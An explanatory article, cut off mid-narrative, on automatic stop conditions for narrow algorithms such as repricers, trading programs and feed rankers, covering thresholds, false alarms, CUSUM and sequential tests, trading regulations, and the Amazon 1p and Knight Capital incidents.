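# Which narrow deployed algorithms should stop automatically when they cause harm

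## What is a harm-triggered stop condition?

A harm-triggered stop condition is a rule, fixed in advance, that halts or limits an automated system when a measured sign of harm crosses a threshold. Many factory machines have one, as does an electric kettle that switches off when it boils dry. Stock exchanges also have them, and suspend trading when prices fall steeply enough.

Narrow deployed algorithms are single-purpose automated systems in live use. An order-execution program takes a fund's instruction to sell a million shares and sells them in small pieces over the day. A feed ranker on a social platform scores the posts a user could see and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. A furnace controller in a factory reads the temperature and adjusts the fuel many times a minute. Each has one job, so its operators can often describe failure in advance and quantify it, though this is much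 easier for the furnace than for the feed. Each also works faster than anyone can supervise, which is the usual argument for stopping it automatically under a set rule.

### One online shop, five parts

On the evening of Friday 12 December 2014, goods from hundreds of small businesses went on sale on Amazon's British site for a penny each. The sellers used RepricerExpress, a program that changes prices automatically to keep them competitive. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) reports that the program got stuck in a self-reinforcing loop of price cuts. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* quotes the maker's promise of competitive listings "24/7 without constant attention", and many sellers were presumably not watching their prices that evening.

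The fault lasted about an hour. One seller reported losing $15,000 of stock in 40 minutes, and Judith Blackford of the baby-clothes shop Kiddymania estimated her loss at about £20,000. Business Insider's *Up To 75 Million Items Were Slashed To 1p* gives the largest estimate of the scale, though the figure came from FeedVisor, a competitor of RepricerExpress. Amazon cancelled most of the orders, but sellers lost the parcels that had already left the warehouse, so their losses depended a good deal on how soon the selling stopped.

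Suppose one of these shops, a costume seller, had given its pricing program a stop condition that halted it when the price fell below cost. Such a rule has five parts.

The *trigger signal* is the quantity that the rule measures. Here it is the price that the program is about to post, compared with what the item costs the shop. The harm is money lost on completed sales. The shop could measure that directly, but a loss appears in the accounts only after the costume has shipped. The rule uses the price as a stand-in for harm because it is available earlier.

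The *threshold* is the level of the trigger signal at which the rule acts. Amazon staff, answering a seller on the company's forum, give a formula for a minimum price: item cost plus Amazon's fees plus the smallest profit that the seller wants. In symbols, the rule stops the program when

p < c + f + m

where p is the price, c the cost, f the fees and m the profit. If a costume costs the shop £8 and the fees come to £3, then setting m at zero puts the threshold at £11, and the rule acts only on a real loss. Setting m at £1 moves the threshold to £12. The stop then comes sooner, and it comes more often.

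The *action* is what the rule does to the system. *Potential pricing errors*, a help page from the pricing-software firm Repricer.com, describes a stop of this kind on Amazon's marketplace. Sellers enter a minimum and a maximum price for each product, and Amazon deactivates any listing priced outside that range while the seller's other listings stay active. This works for a typing error on one costume, but less well for a looping program, which keeps running and pushes thousands of listings out of range one after another. A seller worried about loops would want a rule that counts how many listings have hit their minimum in the last few minutes and halts the program itself if too many have.

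*Authority to act* is the power to make the stop take effect. The shop can give that power to a program in advance, or it can have the program send an alert and leave the decision to a person. An alert does little if the person who receives it can't make the stop happen. In 2014 the people who were losing money had very little authority to act. A seller quoted by Business Insider telephoned Amazon within the hour and got reassurances. Fifty hours later she reached someone who stopped two of her 30 remaining orders.

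The *restart rule* specifies when the stopped system may run again and who decides. On Amazon, a deactivated listing stays down until the seller revises the price. A rule that only waited ten minutes before switching the pricing program back on would have restarted the loop that Friday evening.

### Circuit breakers, anomaly halts, kill switches and interlocks

People use these names loosely and sometimes apply more than one to the same device. The clearest way to tell them apart is by what triggers the stop and what ends it.

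| Kind of stop | What sets it off | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A trigger signal crosses its threshold | A set time runs out, or a check succeeds |
| Anomaly-triggered halt | The system departs from its usual pattern | Someone finds the cause, or judges the behaviour harmless |
| Kill switch | A person or a program works the control | Someone deliberately restarts the system |
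| Interlock | A dangerous condition holds, such as an open guard | The condition clears; starting again takes a separate command |

Software engineers have a precise version of the circuit breaker, which Fowler (2014) sets out in a few lines of code in *Circuit Breaker*. A program that depends on a remote service counts its failed calls, and any success resets the count to zero. In his example, five failures in a row trip the breaker. Every call then returns an error at once, without reaching the service. After a waiting period, the breaker lets a single trial call through. If the call succeeds, normal traffic resumes, and if it fails, the wait starts again. Fowler points out that the electrical breaker in a building has to be reset by hand. The electrical breaker therefore fits the table only partly, because it trips by itself when the current crosses a threshold but stays off until someone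 resets it, like a kill switch.

The emergency stop button on a factory machine is the model for a manual kill switch. In *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop override every other function of the machine, and that it stay in effect until someone resets it by hand. The reset must not start the machine. ISO adds that the operator should be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. This presupposes that stopping is safe, and ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

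An interlock, by contrast, needs no decision from anyone. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines it as a device that prevents hazardous machine functions under specified conditions, generally for as long as a guard is open. Opening the guard on a running machine triggers a stop command. Closing it allows the machine to run again but does not restart it. For the pricing program, an interlock would be a separate check between the program and the marketplace that blocks any price below cost.

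Unlike the other halts, an anomaly-triggered halt may have a trigger that is unrelated to harm. An anomaly is unusual behaviour. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of ways to reduce false alarms, starts from Hawkins's older definition of an anomaly as an observation so far from the others that it arouses suspicion of a different cause. The survey then separates several meanings of the word. An anomaly can be a rare event, an event far from the clusters into which ordinary events fall, or an event that is abnormal in some other sense. Rarity and distance are statistical properties, and a detector can measure either without measuring damage.

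The costume shop shows that an anomaly detector can stop a program when it is doing no harm and miss the harm when it occurs. In the first week of November, the shop cuts the price of 400 Halloween costumes by half, all still above cost. Nothing like this has happened since the previous year, so the detector may well halt the program and needlessly end the sale. Suppose instead that the supplier raises the price of a wig from £8 to £12. With £3 of fees, the wig costs the shop £15, but the program keeps selling it at £14, a few each day, for months. The shop loses £1 on each wig, and the detector finds nothing because each day looks like the one before.

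The advantage of an anomaly detector is that it can catch faults that nobody thought to list. It needs only a record of normal behaviour, while a harm trigger needs someone to have decided what counts as harm. But the record has to be good. According to the survey, a poor estimate of how often an event occurs can produce very large numbers of false alarms and missed anomalies, and a shop with six weeks of sales data will have poor estimates for most events. An anomaly is a good reason to investigate, but whether it justifies a halt depends on how much disruption a needless halt would cause.

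### Short of switching off

A stop condition can slow or limit a system instead of shutting it down. The mildest action is to slow it, for example by letting the pricing program change each price only once an hour. A stronger action is to limit each step, such as by capping each price cut at 10 percent. With both in place, a £20 costume would need 73 cuts to reach a penny, which would take about three days. A shopkeeper who looked at the screen once over that weekend would have caught the problem.

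A *fallback* is the simpler or safer mode that takes over when the algorithm stops. For the shop, it might be a fixed list price the owner entered months ago, which is slightly out of date but far above a penny. Fowler gives examples from other software: a shop can queue a card payment to authorise later, and a page that cannot fetch fresh data can show stale data if it is good enough. The last resort is to shut off completely, which removes the listing so that the shop can't lose money on the costume but can't sell it either.

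ISO requires that a machine's emergency stop create no new hazard, so the machine may have to slow down in a controlled way or shut down in a fixed sequence. Some parts may have to stay powered throughout. One of ISO's examples is a magnetic chuck, which grips the workpiece by magnetism and could release it while it is still spinning if the power were cut.

### False stops and missed stops

A stop condition can fail by acting or by not acting. A *false stop* is a halt that occurs when there is no ongoing harm it could prevent. For example, the shop decides to sell its last vampire capes at a loss to free the shelf, and the rule takes the listings down. A halt is also false if it comes after the loop has ended and the penny orders have shipped, because the harm was real but it is too late to prevent any of it.

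Online sellers often face false stops. In *Fix Potential Low Price Error, But Price Isn't Low*, a seller posting as Seller_G8SwOKeV38bb2 reports activating more than 12,000 listings and finding thousands of them inactive because of a suspected low price, although the prices were within the limits the seller had set. This is one person's account, and Amazon may have been comparing the prices with something else. If it is accurate, a rule meant to protect sellers from losses stopped this seller from selling a large part of their stock.

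A *missed stop* is harm that continues because the stop condition did not act. The £14 wig is an example. An anomaly detector misses it, and a cost-based rule can miss it just as easily, because a trigger signal is only as reliable as the figures it uses. If nobody has entered the supplier's new price, the rule still uses a cost of £8 and a threshold of £11, so £14 appears safely above the threshold.

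False stops can also lead to missed ones. People who suffer enough false stops find ways round the device, which then fails to stop the machine when it should. ISO calls such workarounds "defeat". Its standard lists coins, string and adhesive tape among the everyday objects that people can use to bypass an interlock, and devotes a chapter to designing machines so that workers have less reason to try.

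### From looms to news feeds

Automatic stops are older than computers. According to Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, Toyoda's early power loom stopped when the weft thread broke or ran out, because running without it produced damaged cloth. Railway engineers built interlockings that keep a signal from showing "proceed" until the route ahead is safe. Makers of industrial machines applied the same principle to guards and gates.

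Financial markets took up the idea after October 1987. In four trading days the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell 31 percent, with a drop of 22.6 percent on 19 October alone. Some of the selling was close to automatic, because institutions that used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall, sold with little regard to price. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), set up to investigate, recommended circuit breakers coordinated across the markets for stocks, futures and options. It argued that a pause would let firms settle up and confirm that everyone was solvent, and would give buyers time to appear. It acknowledged that halts can interfere with hedging and lock investors in. Its most persuasive point was that the market had stopped anyway, as order systems clogged, communication lines jammed, and exchanges suspended individual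 stocks ad hoc. Since trading will break down somewhere in a market under that much strain, the Task Force thought it better to decide beforehand where to halt it.

By June, Gould (1988) was testifying that a presidential working group had agreed on coordinated breakers. US markets adopted them that year, but none was triggered for the next nine years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, the threshold for the first halt was a 250-point fall in the Dow. That was about 11 percent of the index on the eve of the 1987 crash. By 1996 the index had risen so far that 250 points was only about 4 percent, so a much smaller percentage fall could halt trading even though nobody had made the rule stricter.

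The markets had raised the first threshold to 350 points by 27 October 1997, when the Dow crossed it. In *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), staff of the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, judged that the threshold had been too low. The index had fallen 4.54 percent, a drop it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the staff found little sign that the market was running out of buyers. After the 30-minute halt, prices fell to the next threshold within 24 minutes and trading closed early. The staff suspected that fear of the closure had sped up the fall. In this *magnet effect*, prices move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt.

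The idea reached social media during the pandemic. Facebook relied on fact-checkers, but Fortune (2020) reported complaints from critics that the fact-checkers typically responded days late, after a false story had already reached an enormous audience. Simpson and Conner (2020) proposed a "virality circuit breaker" in *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. When a post about the virus spread unusually fast, the platform would stop recommending it until moderators had reviewed it, though users could still share it. Simpson and Conner took the parallel with stock exchanges from Ellen Goodman, a scholar of information policy. Goodman argued for such a breaker the same summer in *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*, and noted a report that Facebook was already piloting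 one.

The parallel is weakest at the trigger signal. An exchange can measure the fall in an index directly. A platform can count shares just as easily, but a post may be spreading fast because it is false and alarming or because it is true and urgent. Simpson and Conner proposed looking for further markers, such as a resemblance to claims fact-checkers had already debunked or a history of false posts from the same account, and testing those markers on past cases before relying on them.

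## How should a threshold weigh false stops against missed harm?

The right threshold depends on what a false stop costs and how much harm a missed stop lets through. An operator who sees a worrying signal can stop the algorithm or let it run. Let p be the probability that harm is under way, B the harm that a stop would avert and C the cost of stopping. Letting the algorithm run means losing B with probability p, so the expected loss is pB. Stopping costs C whether or not there was any harm. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

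pB > C

or, dividing both sides by B, when p is greater than C/B. If a stop costs $10,000 and would avert $1 million of harm, C/B is 1%, and the operator should stop on a 2% chance of harm. If it would avert only $50,000, C/B is 20%, and the operator should let the algorithm run until harm is a good deal more likely.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this way of weighing false stops against missed harm to 1922. It shows that C/B is the best threshold as long as the probabilities are calibrated, which means that harm occurs 20% of the time when the detector puts its chance at 20%. Many detectors produce only a score, so the operator has to check past records to find how often harm occurred at each score.

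B is easy to overstate. It includes only the harm that stopping now would avert, so it excludes harm that has already happened and harm that the fallback will cause. If the halt comes after the penny orders have shipped, B is zero.

C can also vary. For example, halting a looping pricing program loses few sales that anyone wanted. *The threshold model revisited* sets out a version of the rule for doctors that allows for this, in which a doctor puts separate values on treating a sick patient, treating a healthy one, leaving a sick one untreated and leaving a healthy one alone. For an algorithm, let F be the loss from a false stop and M the extra loss from a missed stop compared with a timely one. The threshold is then F/(F + M). If stopping causes the same loss whether or not the algorithm is doing harm, F equals C and M equals B − C, which gives C/B again.

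### Why most alarms can be false

An operator usually has an alarm to go on rather than a probability. Suppose that harm occurs in 1 hour of every 1,000. The detector catches 95% of the harmful hours and fires in 1% of the harmless ones, which sounds like a good detector. Over 100,000 hours it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful hours | 95 | 5 | 100 |
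| Harmless hours | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All hours | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7%, are true. If each stop costs $10,000 (C), stopping at every alarm costs $10.94 million. If each true stop averts $1 million of harm (B), the stops avert $95 million, far more than they cost. If each averts $50,000, they avert only $4.75 million, and the operator would do better to turn the detector off. The break-even value of B is about $115,000.

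Catching more of the harm barely improves these odds. Even if a detector caught every harmful hour, only 9.1% of its alarms would be right. Cutting false alarms instead, from 1% of harmless hours to 0.1%, would make 49% of alarms right, and stopping would then be worthwhile even at $50,000. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson similarly concludes that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate limits how well software can detect intruders on computer networks.

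False alarms do further damage when a person decides whether to act on them. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add a compliance rate to the cost rule for weather warnings. If people act on a share q of the alarms, each alarm has an expected cost of

qC + (1 − q)pB

With B at $1 million, an alarm costs $10,000 if staff always act on it. If they act on only a third of alarms, it costs about $61,000, mostly from harm they fail to prevent. Roulston and Smith make the compliance rate, q, depend on the false alarm rate, so a threshold somewhat above C/B may avert more harm because people keep believing the alarms when fewer are false. For an automatic stop, q is 100% until somebody disables it.

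### Adding up evidence over time

So far the detector has judged each hour separately. Harm often starts small and persists, and a run of slightly bad hours can be stronger evidence than one very bad hour. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of how far the readings exceed their normal level:

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + x(n) − μ − k)

Here x(n) is the latest reading, μ is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The system stops when the total, which starts at zero, exceeds a threshold h.

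Suppose the costume shop normally gets 10 complaints a day and sets k at 2 and h at 8. A day with 14 complaints adds 2 to the total, so five such days in a row raise it from zero to 10, which exceeds h and stops the pricing program. A single day with 25 complaints adds 13, which is also enough to stop it. An ordinary day subtracts 2, but the total never falls below zero, so months of good service can't offset complaints from a later fault.

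*Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture notes by Bourazas (2026), recommends setting k at half the shift that the operator most wants to detect. His worked example has ten normal samples followed by ten from a process whose average has risen by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely readings vary. No single sample crosses the conventional limit of three standard deviations, but the CUSUM crosses its threshold on the third sample after the change. This was lucky, because the average wait for a shift of that size would be about 22 samples, according to an approximation in the same notes.

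Raising h reduces false alarms but delays true ones. The figures below come from the SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a manual page for statistical software. They apply to a CUSUM that detects only increases, with k set to half a standard deviation.

| Threshold h, in standard deviations | Average readings before a false alarm | Average readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Average readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation |
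|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 38.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 51.3 |

Each step up in the threshold nearly triples the time between false alarms but adds only two readings to the delay in detecting the larger shift. In general, the false alarm rate falls exponentially as the threshold rises, while the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold, according to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a 2021 survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues.

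The cost rule can help choose between two rows of the table. With one reading an hour, raising h from 4 to 5 prevents about 17 false stops a year, which saves $167,000 if each costs $10,000. If faults that shift the readings by one standard deviation occur five times a year, the higher threshold also allows ten more hours of harm a year. It is therefore worth using if an hour of harm costs less than about $17,000.

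The interval between readings matters just as much. Xie and colleagues note that a delay of 60 readings lasts two months for a daily measurement and one second for a sensor that takes 60 readings a second. An order-execution program that checks itself many times a second can therefore use a high threshold and still stop quickly, while a shop that counts complaints once a day may have to accept more false stops.

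These figures assume that each reading is independent of the last, which is often untrue in live systems. Complaints, prices and shares of a post all come in bursts. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 readings on average gives one every 38 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5. An operator who used a textbook threshold would then get about five times as many false stops as expected. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the ones before it and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

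### The trouble with checking repeatedly

Many monitors use a significance test instead. The test compares recent data with normal data and raises an alarm if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The 5% applies to a single check, so a monitor that checks every hour has many chances to raise a false alarm.

Medical researchers met this problem when they checked a trial's results before it had finished. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, describe McPherson's calculation that ten looks at accumulating data, each at the 5% level, raise the chance of a false positive to nearly 20%. Ten independent tests would raise it to 40%, but the chance is lower here because each look reuses data from the one before. A monitor that tests only the latest hour's data runs independent tests,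 so over a day of 24 tests at the 5% level, it has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm.

McPherson's remedy was to use a stricter significance level at each look. With ten looks, a level of 1.07% brings the overall false alarm rate back to 5%. This works when researchers plan a trial's looks in advance. But a live algorithm may run for years, and as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes, the chance of a false alarm at any fixed level approaches 100% as monitoring goes on.

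Some monitors use a rule of thumb instead of a statistical test, which can be worse. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which the underlying distribution of the data did not change. The population stability index, a popular measure, sorts incoming data into bins and compares the proportions with those in a reference set. At its usual threshold of 0.2, it raised an alarm on 29 or 30 of the 30 days when each day's batch had 50 or 100 records. With 250 records, it raised an alarm on less than one of the 30 days on average. Fifty records spread over ten bins leave about five in each, so the proportions vary widely by chance, and the fixed threshold doesn't account for that. Repeated checking explains little of the high alarm rate.

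Sequential tests let an operator check as often as they like. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) developed them for A/B tests, in which a website shows two versions of a page to different users and compares the results. Such a test works like a bet against the claim that all is well. Suppose that 1% of a program's orders normally go wrong and that the operator is worried about a rise to 2%. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each bad order doubles the money, and each good order reduces it by about 1%. The bet is fair while the true error rate is 1%, but the money tends to grow if the rate is 2%.

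The program stops if the money ever reaches $20. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) gives the general result that, if nothing is wrong, such a bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, however often anyone checks. At an error rate of 2%, the gambler would typically reach $20 after about 770 orders.

Netflix uses sequential tests on new software. Its engineers first release a new version to a small group, in a process called a canary test. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that the method detected bugs and slowdowns while keeping false alarms within its limit, and that it allows a program to stop a bad release without a developer watching.

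Researchers have since extended the idea to machine-learning models in use. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) justifies strict control of false alarms partly on the grounds that an alarm may trigger costly measures. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's average error has risen too far above its normal level, so a harmless change in the incoming data need not cause an alarm.

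The gambler's method suits a new release better than it suits a program that has run well for years. After 10,000 orders at the normal 1% error rate, the $1 has typically shrunk to almost nothing, and if the error rate then doubles, it takes nearly 9,000 more orders to reach $20. A CUSUM reacts much faster to a late fault because its total never falls below zero. But a CUSUM left running long enough will certainly give a false alarm.

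A 5% limit on false alarms also does not determine the probability of harm once the alarm sounds, which is p in the cost rule. In the gambler example, $20 means that the record of orders is 20 times as likely at the harmful error rate as at the normal one. If the probability of harm was 1 in 1,000 beforehand, that evidence raises it to only about 2%. The cost rule stops the program at about $10 if B is $1 million and at about $250 if B is $50,000, so the conventional $20 is too high in the first case and far too low in the second.

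### Waiting, slowing down and starting again

A persistence requirement delays the stop until the signal has stayed above its threshold for a set time or number of readings. In the base-rate example, suppose harm lasts at least two hours and the detector's mistakes in one hour are unrelated to those in the next. Two alarms in a row then raise the probability of harm from 8.7% to about 90%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for a similar reason. Acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

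The gain is smaller if whatever caused the first false alarm is still there an hour later. A Halloween sale that looks abnormal at noon will still look abnormal at one o'clock. In industry, designers can sometimes confirm an alarm without waiting by requiring several sensors to agree.

Whether to wait before stopping depends on how fast the harm accumulates. The basic rule compares stopping now with never stopping, but an operator can also look again in an hour. Suppose the $1 million of harm would build up evenly over ten hours, and the operator would know after one more hour whether the alarm is true. Stopping now costs $10,000. Waiting costs $110,000 if the alarm is true ($100,000 for an hour of harm and $10,000 for the stop) and nothing if it is false. With p at 8.7%, the expected cost of waiting is about $9,600, so waiting is slightly cheaper. If all the harm would arrive within the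 hour, the expected cost of waiting would be about $87,000. The RepricerExpress fault lasted about an hour, so a rule that needed two hourly alarms would not have helped.

A graded response avoids some of the difficulty by starting with something cheaper than a full stop. Suppose that slowing the program costs $500 and prevents 60% of a $50,000 harm, while stopping it costs $10,000 and prevents all of it. Slowing is worthwhile once the probability of harm, p, exceeds $500/$30,000, or 1.7%. A full stop costs a further $9,500 and prevents a further $20,000 of harm, so it is worthwhile only above 47.5%. At 8.7%, the operator should slow the program and leave it running. The threshold for a full stop was 20% without the option to slow the program, so having a cheaper way to limit the harm is a reason to use the full stop less often.

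The response to a crossed threshold can also begin with an investigation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends that when a medical system's data change significantly, its operators test whether its performance has fallen and then find out which patients the fault affects.

These calculations need an accurate estimate of how well the fallback works. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) studies robots that hand over to a fallback when they are too uncertain. When errors were weighted 20 times as heavily as handovers, the best uncertainty limit was 0.236, and the robot handed over often. When errors carried little weight, the best limit was 1.0, and the robot never handed over. The model gives each handover a fixed penalty and leaves out later failures of the fallback. If the shop's fallback is a price list from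 before its supplier raised prices, some of the harm will continue after the stop, and B is smaller than it looks.

The threshold for restarting should usually be lower than the one for stopping. A heater that turned on and off at exactly 20 degrees would switch constantly, so a thermostat might turn it on at 19 and off at 21. Similarly, a pricing program might stop when 50 listings hit their minimum price within ten minutes and become eligible to restart when fewer than 5 have done so for half an hour. The gap should be wider when stopping and restarting is more disruptive or expensive.

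For many algorithms, though, stopping changes the signal that triggered the stop. A halted pricing program pushes no listings to their minimum, so the count drops to zero whether or not anyone has fixed the fault. A low count therefore isn't evidence that restarting is safe. The shop would need to run the program on a few listings first, much as Fowler's software breaker lets a single call through as a test.

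### Where the calculation fails

The cost rule requires a base rate, and operators of new systems rarely have a good one. If harm occurs in 1 hour of 10,000 rather than 1 of 1,000, only about 0.9% of the same detector's alarms are correct, and stopping no longer pays even when the harm would cost $1 million. A thousand hours without harm would hardly help the operator tell which rate applies, since the chance of such a record is 37% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one.

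Stopping an algorithm can make the base rate of harm harder to learn, because nobody sees what the algorithm would have done. A stop that prevented harm can leave the same record as a false stop. Operators can sometimes replay the inputs offline, but a replay can't show how customers or other traders would have responded.

The shortage of evidence is much worse for rare disasters. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many trials without a failure a regulator should require before approving an AI model, assuming that approving an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 to that standard takes 915 trials, while ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes 92,097, or ten and a half years at one trial an hour.

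The rule also minimises the average cost over many decisions, which does little to protect a firm that one bad hour could bankrupt. Such a firm has good reason to accept more false stops than would minimise its average cost. It could raise B to reflect this, but it would have to rely on a judgement about ruin, because records of ordinary losses can't supply the figure.

Some harms have no agreed weight. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) addresses this problem for a model that helps decide whether a donated kidney stays in sequence, the normal order of offers. The study sets the weight of wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence at 1 and varies the weight of wrongly moving one out from 0.1 to 9. As the second weight rises, the probability needed to keep a kidney in sequence falls from 91% to 10%.

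Working through a range like this is often more useful than arguing over a single price. In the base-rate example, people who can't agree on the exact cost of a harm need only decide whether it is above or below $115,000. Choosing a threshold without stating a price still implies a weighting of the two errors. Flores and colleagues point out that judging a detector by its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, treats both kinds of error as equally bad. In criminal sentencing, that would make a wrongful release as serious as a wrongful imprisonment.

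Finally, the rule adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears them. Suppose a fault does $1 million of harm, of which $50,000 falls on the company running the algorithm and the rest on its customers. If the company counts everyone's losses, its threshold is 1% and it should stop at the 8.7% alarm, but if it counts only its own, its threshold is 20% and it should keep running. A company may also set its threshold too low when others bear most of the cost of a false stop. For example, when a marketplace takes down thousands of correctly priced listings, the sellers lose most of the income.

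## How is a single trading algorithm stopped?

A firm can stop a trading program by blocking its orders one at a time, shutting the program down, or cancelling its orders waiting in the market. Unlike a market-wide halt, these controls don't interrupt anyone else's trading. They sit at different points between the program and the exchange, and a control won't catch a fault that starts between it and the exchange.

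### The checks an order meets

Suppose a fund uses an order-execution program to sell a million shares at about $20 each. The fund's instruction is the *parent order*, and the smaller orders the program sends to the exchanges are *child orders*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, lists the checks a firm must run before sending an order.

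The first checks are on an order's price and size. A price collar blocks any order priced outside set limits. With a 5% collar, an offer to sell at $18 is blocked when the market is at $20. Maximum values and volumes block unusually large orders, such as an offer to sell a million shares at once. These checks are interlocks, which block an order but leave the program running. Traders can't override a *hard block*, but some firms also use *soft blocks*, which show a warning that the trader can dismiss.

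The next limits restrict how often the program acts. RTS 6 requires a cap on messages (new orders, changes and cancellations). It also requires a throttle that disables the trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The throttle can catch a loop in which every order looks normal. If the program sells 2,000 shares at a time, it needs 500 child orders to sell 1 million shares, and a throttle set at 600 would stop a runaway program after 1.2 million.

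Position limits cap the total that the firm has bought or sold. RTS 6 requires firms to count each order toward the limit as soon as they send it. Otherwise a fast program could send a hundred orders, each within the limit, before the first trade report came back. A loss limit takes effect only after the firm has lost money.

Staff monitor the orders that get through, and the monitoring system must generate alerts within five seconds. RTS 6 also requires firms to have *kill functionality*, which lets staff immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm therefore has to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority, says that firms don't need one button wired to every system, but that a single decision must be enough to withdraw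 all orders or any subset. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades or prevent the program from sending new orders, so the firm also needs a way to shut the program down.

As a last resort, someone outside the firm can cut the algorithm off. A broker that lets clients trade through its connection must be able to stop their orders, and an exchange can disconnect a member. Neither can see all the positions the firm holds elsewhere, so they may not know which ones a disconnection will leave exposed.

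### What the law requires

In the United States, the main duty comes from the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* reprints the text, which covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. Their controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the firm over a pre-set credit or capital threshold, orders outside appropriate price or size limits, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

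The rule sets no numerical thresholds. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a firm chooses its own using reasonable business judgement, but should be able to show why it chose each one and how it limits the firm's exposure. RTS 6 is more specific about stopping, since it requires the throttle, the kill functionality and a policy on using it, but it also leaves the firm to decide how many repeats to allow.

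The UK kept RTS 6 when it left the EU. The version on the government's legislation site in June 2026 still contained all these duties, though the site does not show amendments made by the financial regulators. The recent change in the EU is in guidance. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but practice varied and was "not always robust". ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm when they change its thresholds or kill-switch logic. It also advises them to make sure they can suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent.

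Other supervisors have found similar weaknesses. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not properly defined who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how the controls worked. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, recently found firms that had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds.

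### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders and sent them to the market. It still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was full. Knight introduced the fault in 2005, when it moved that counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. If Power Peg ran after that, it could keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

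In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight's new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No second technician checked the work, because no written procedure required it.

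The programme opened on 1 August. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but did not send that information to the router.

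Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened but could not quickly tell where it came from. They had no procedure for such an incident, so technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

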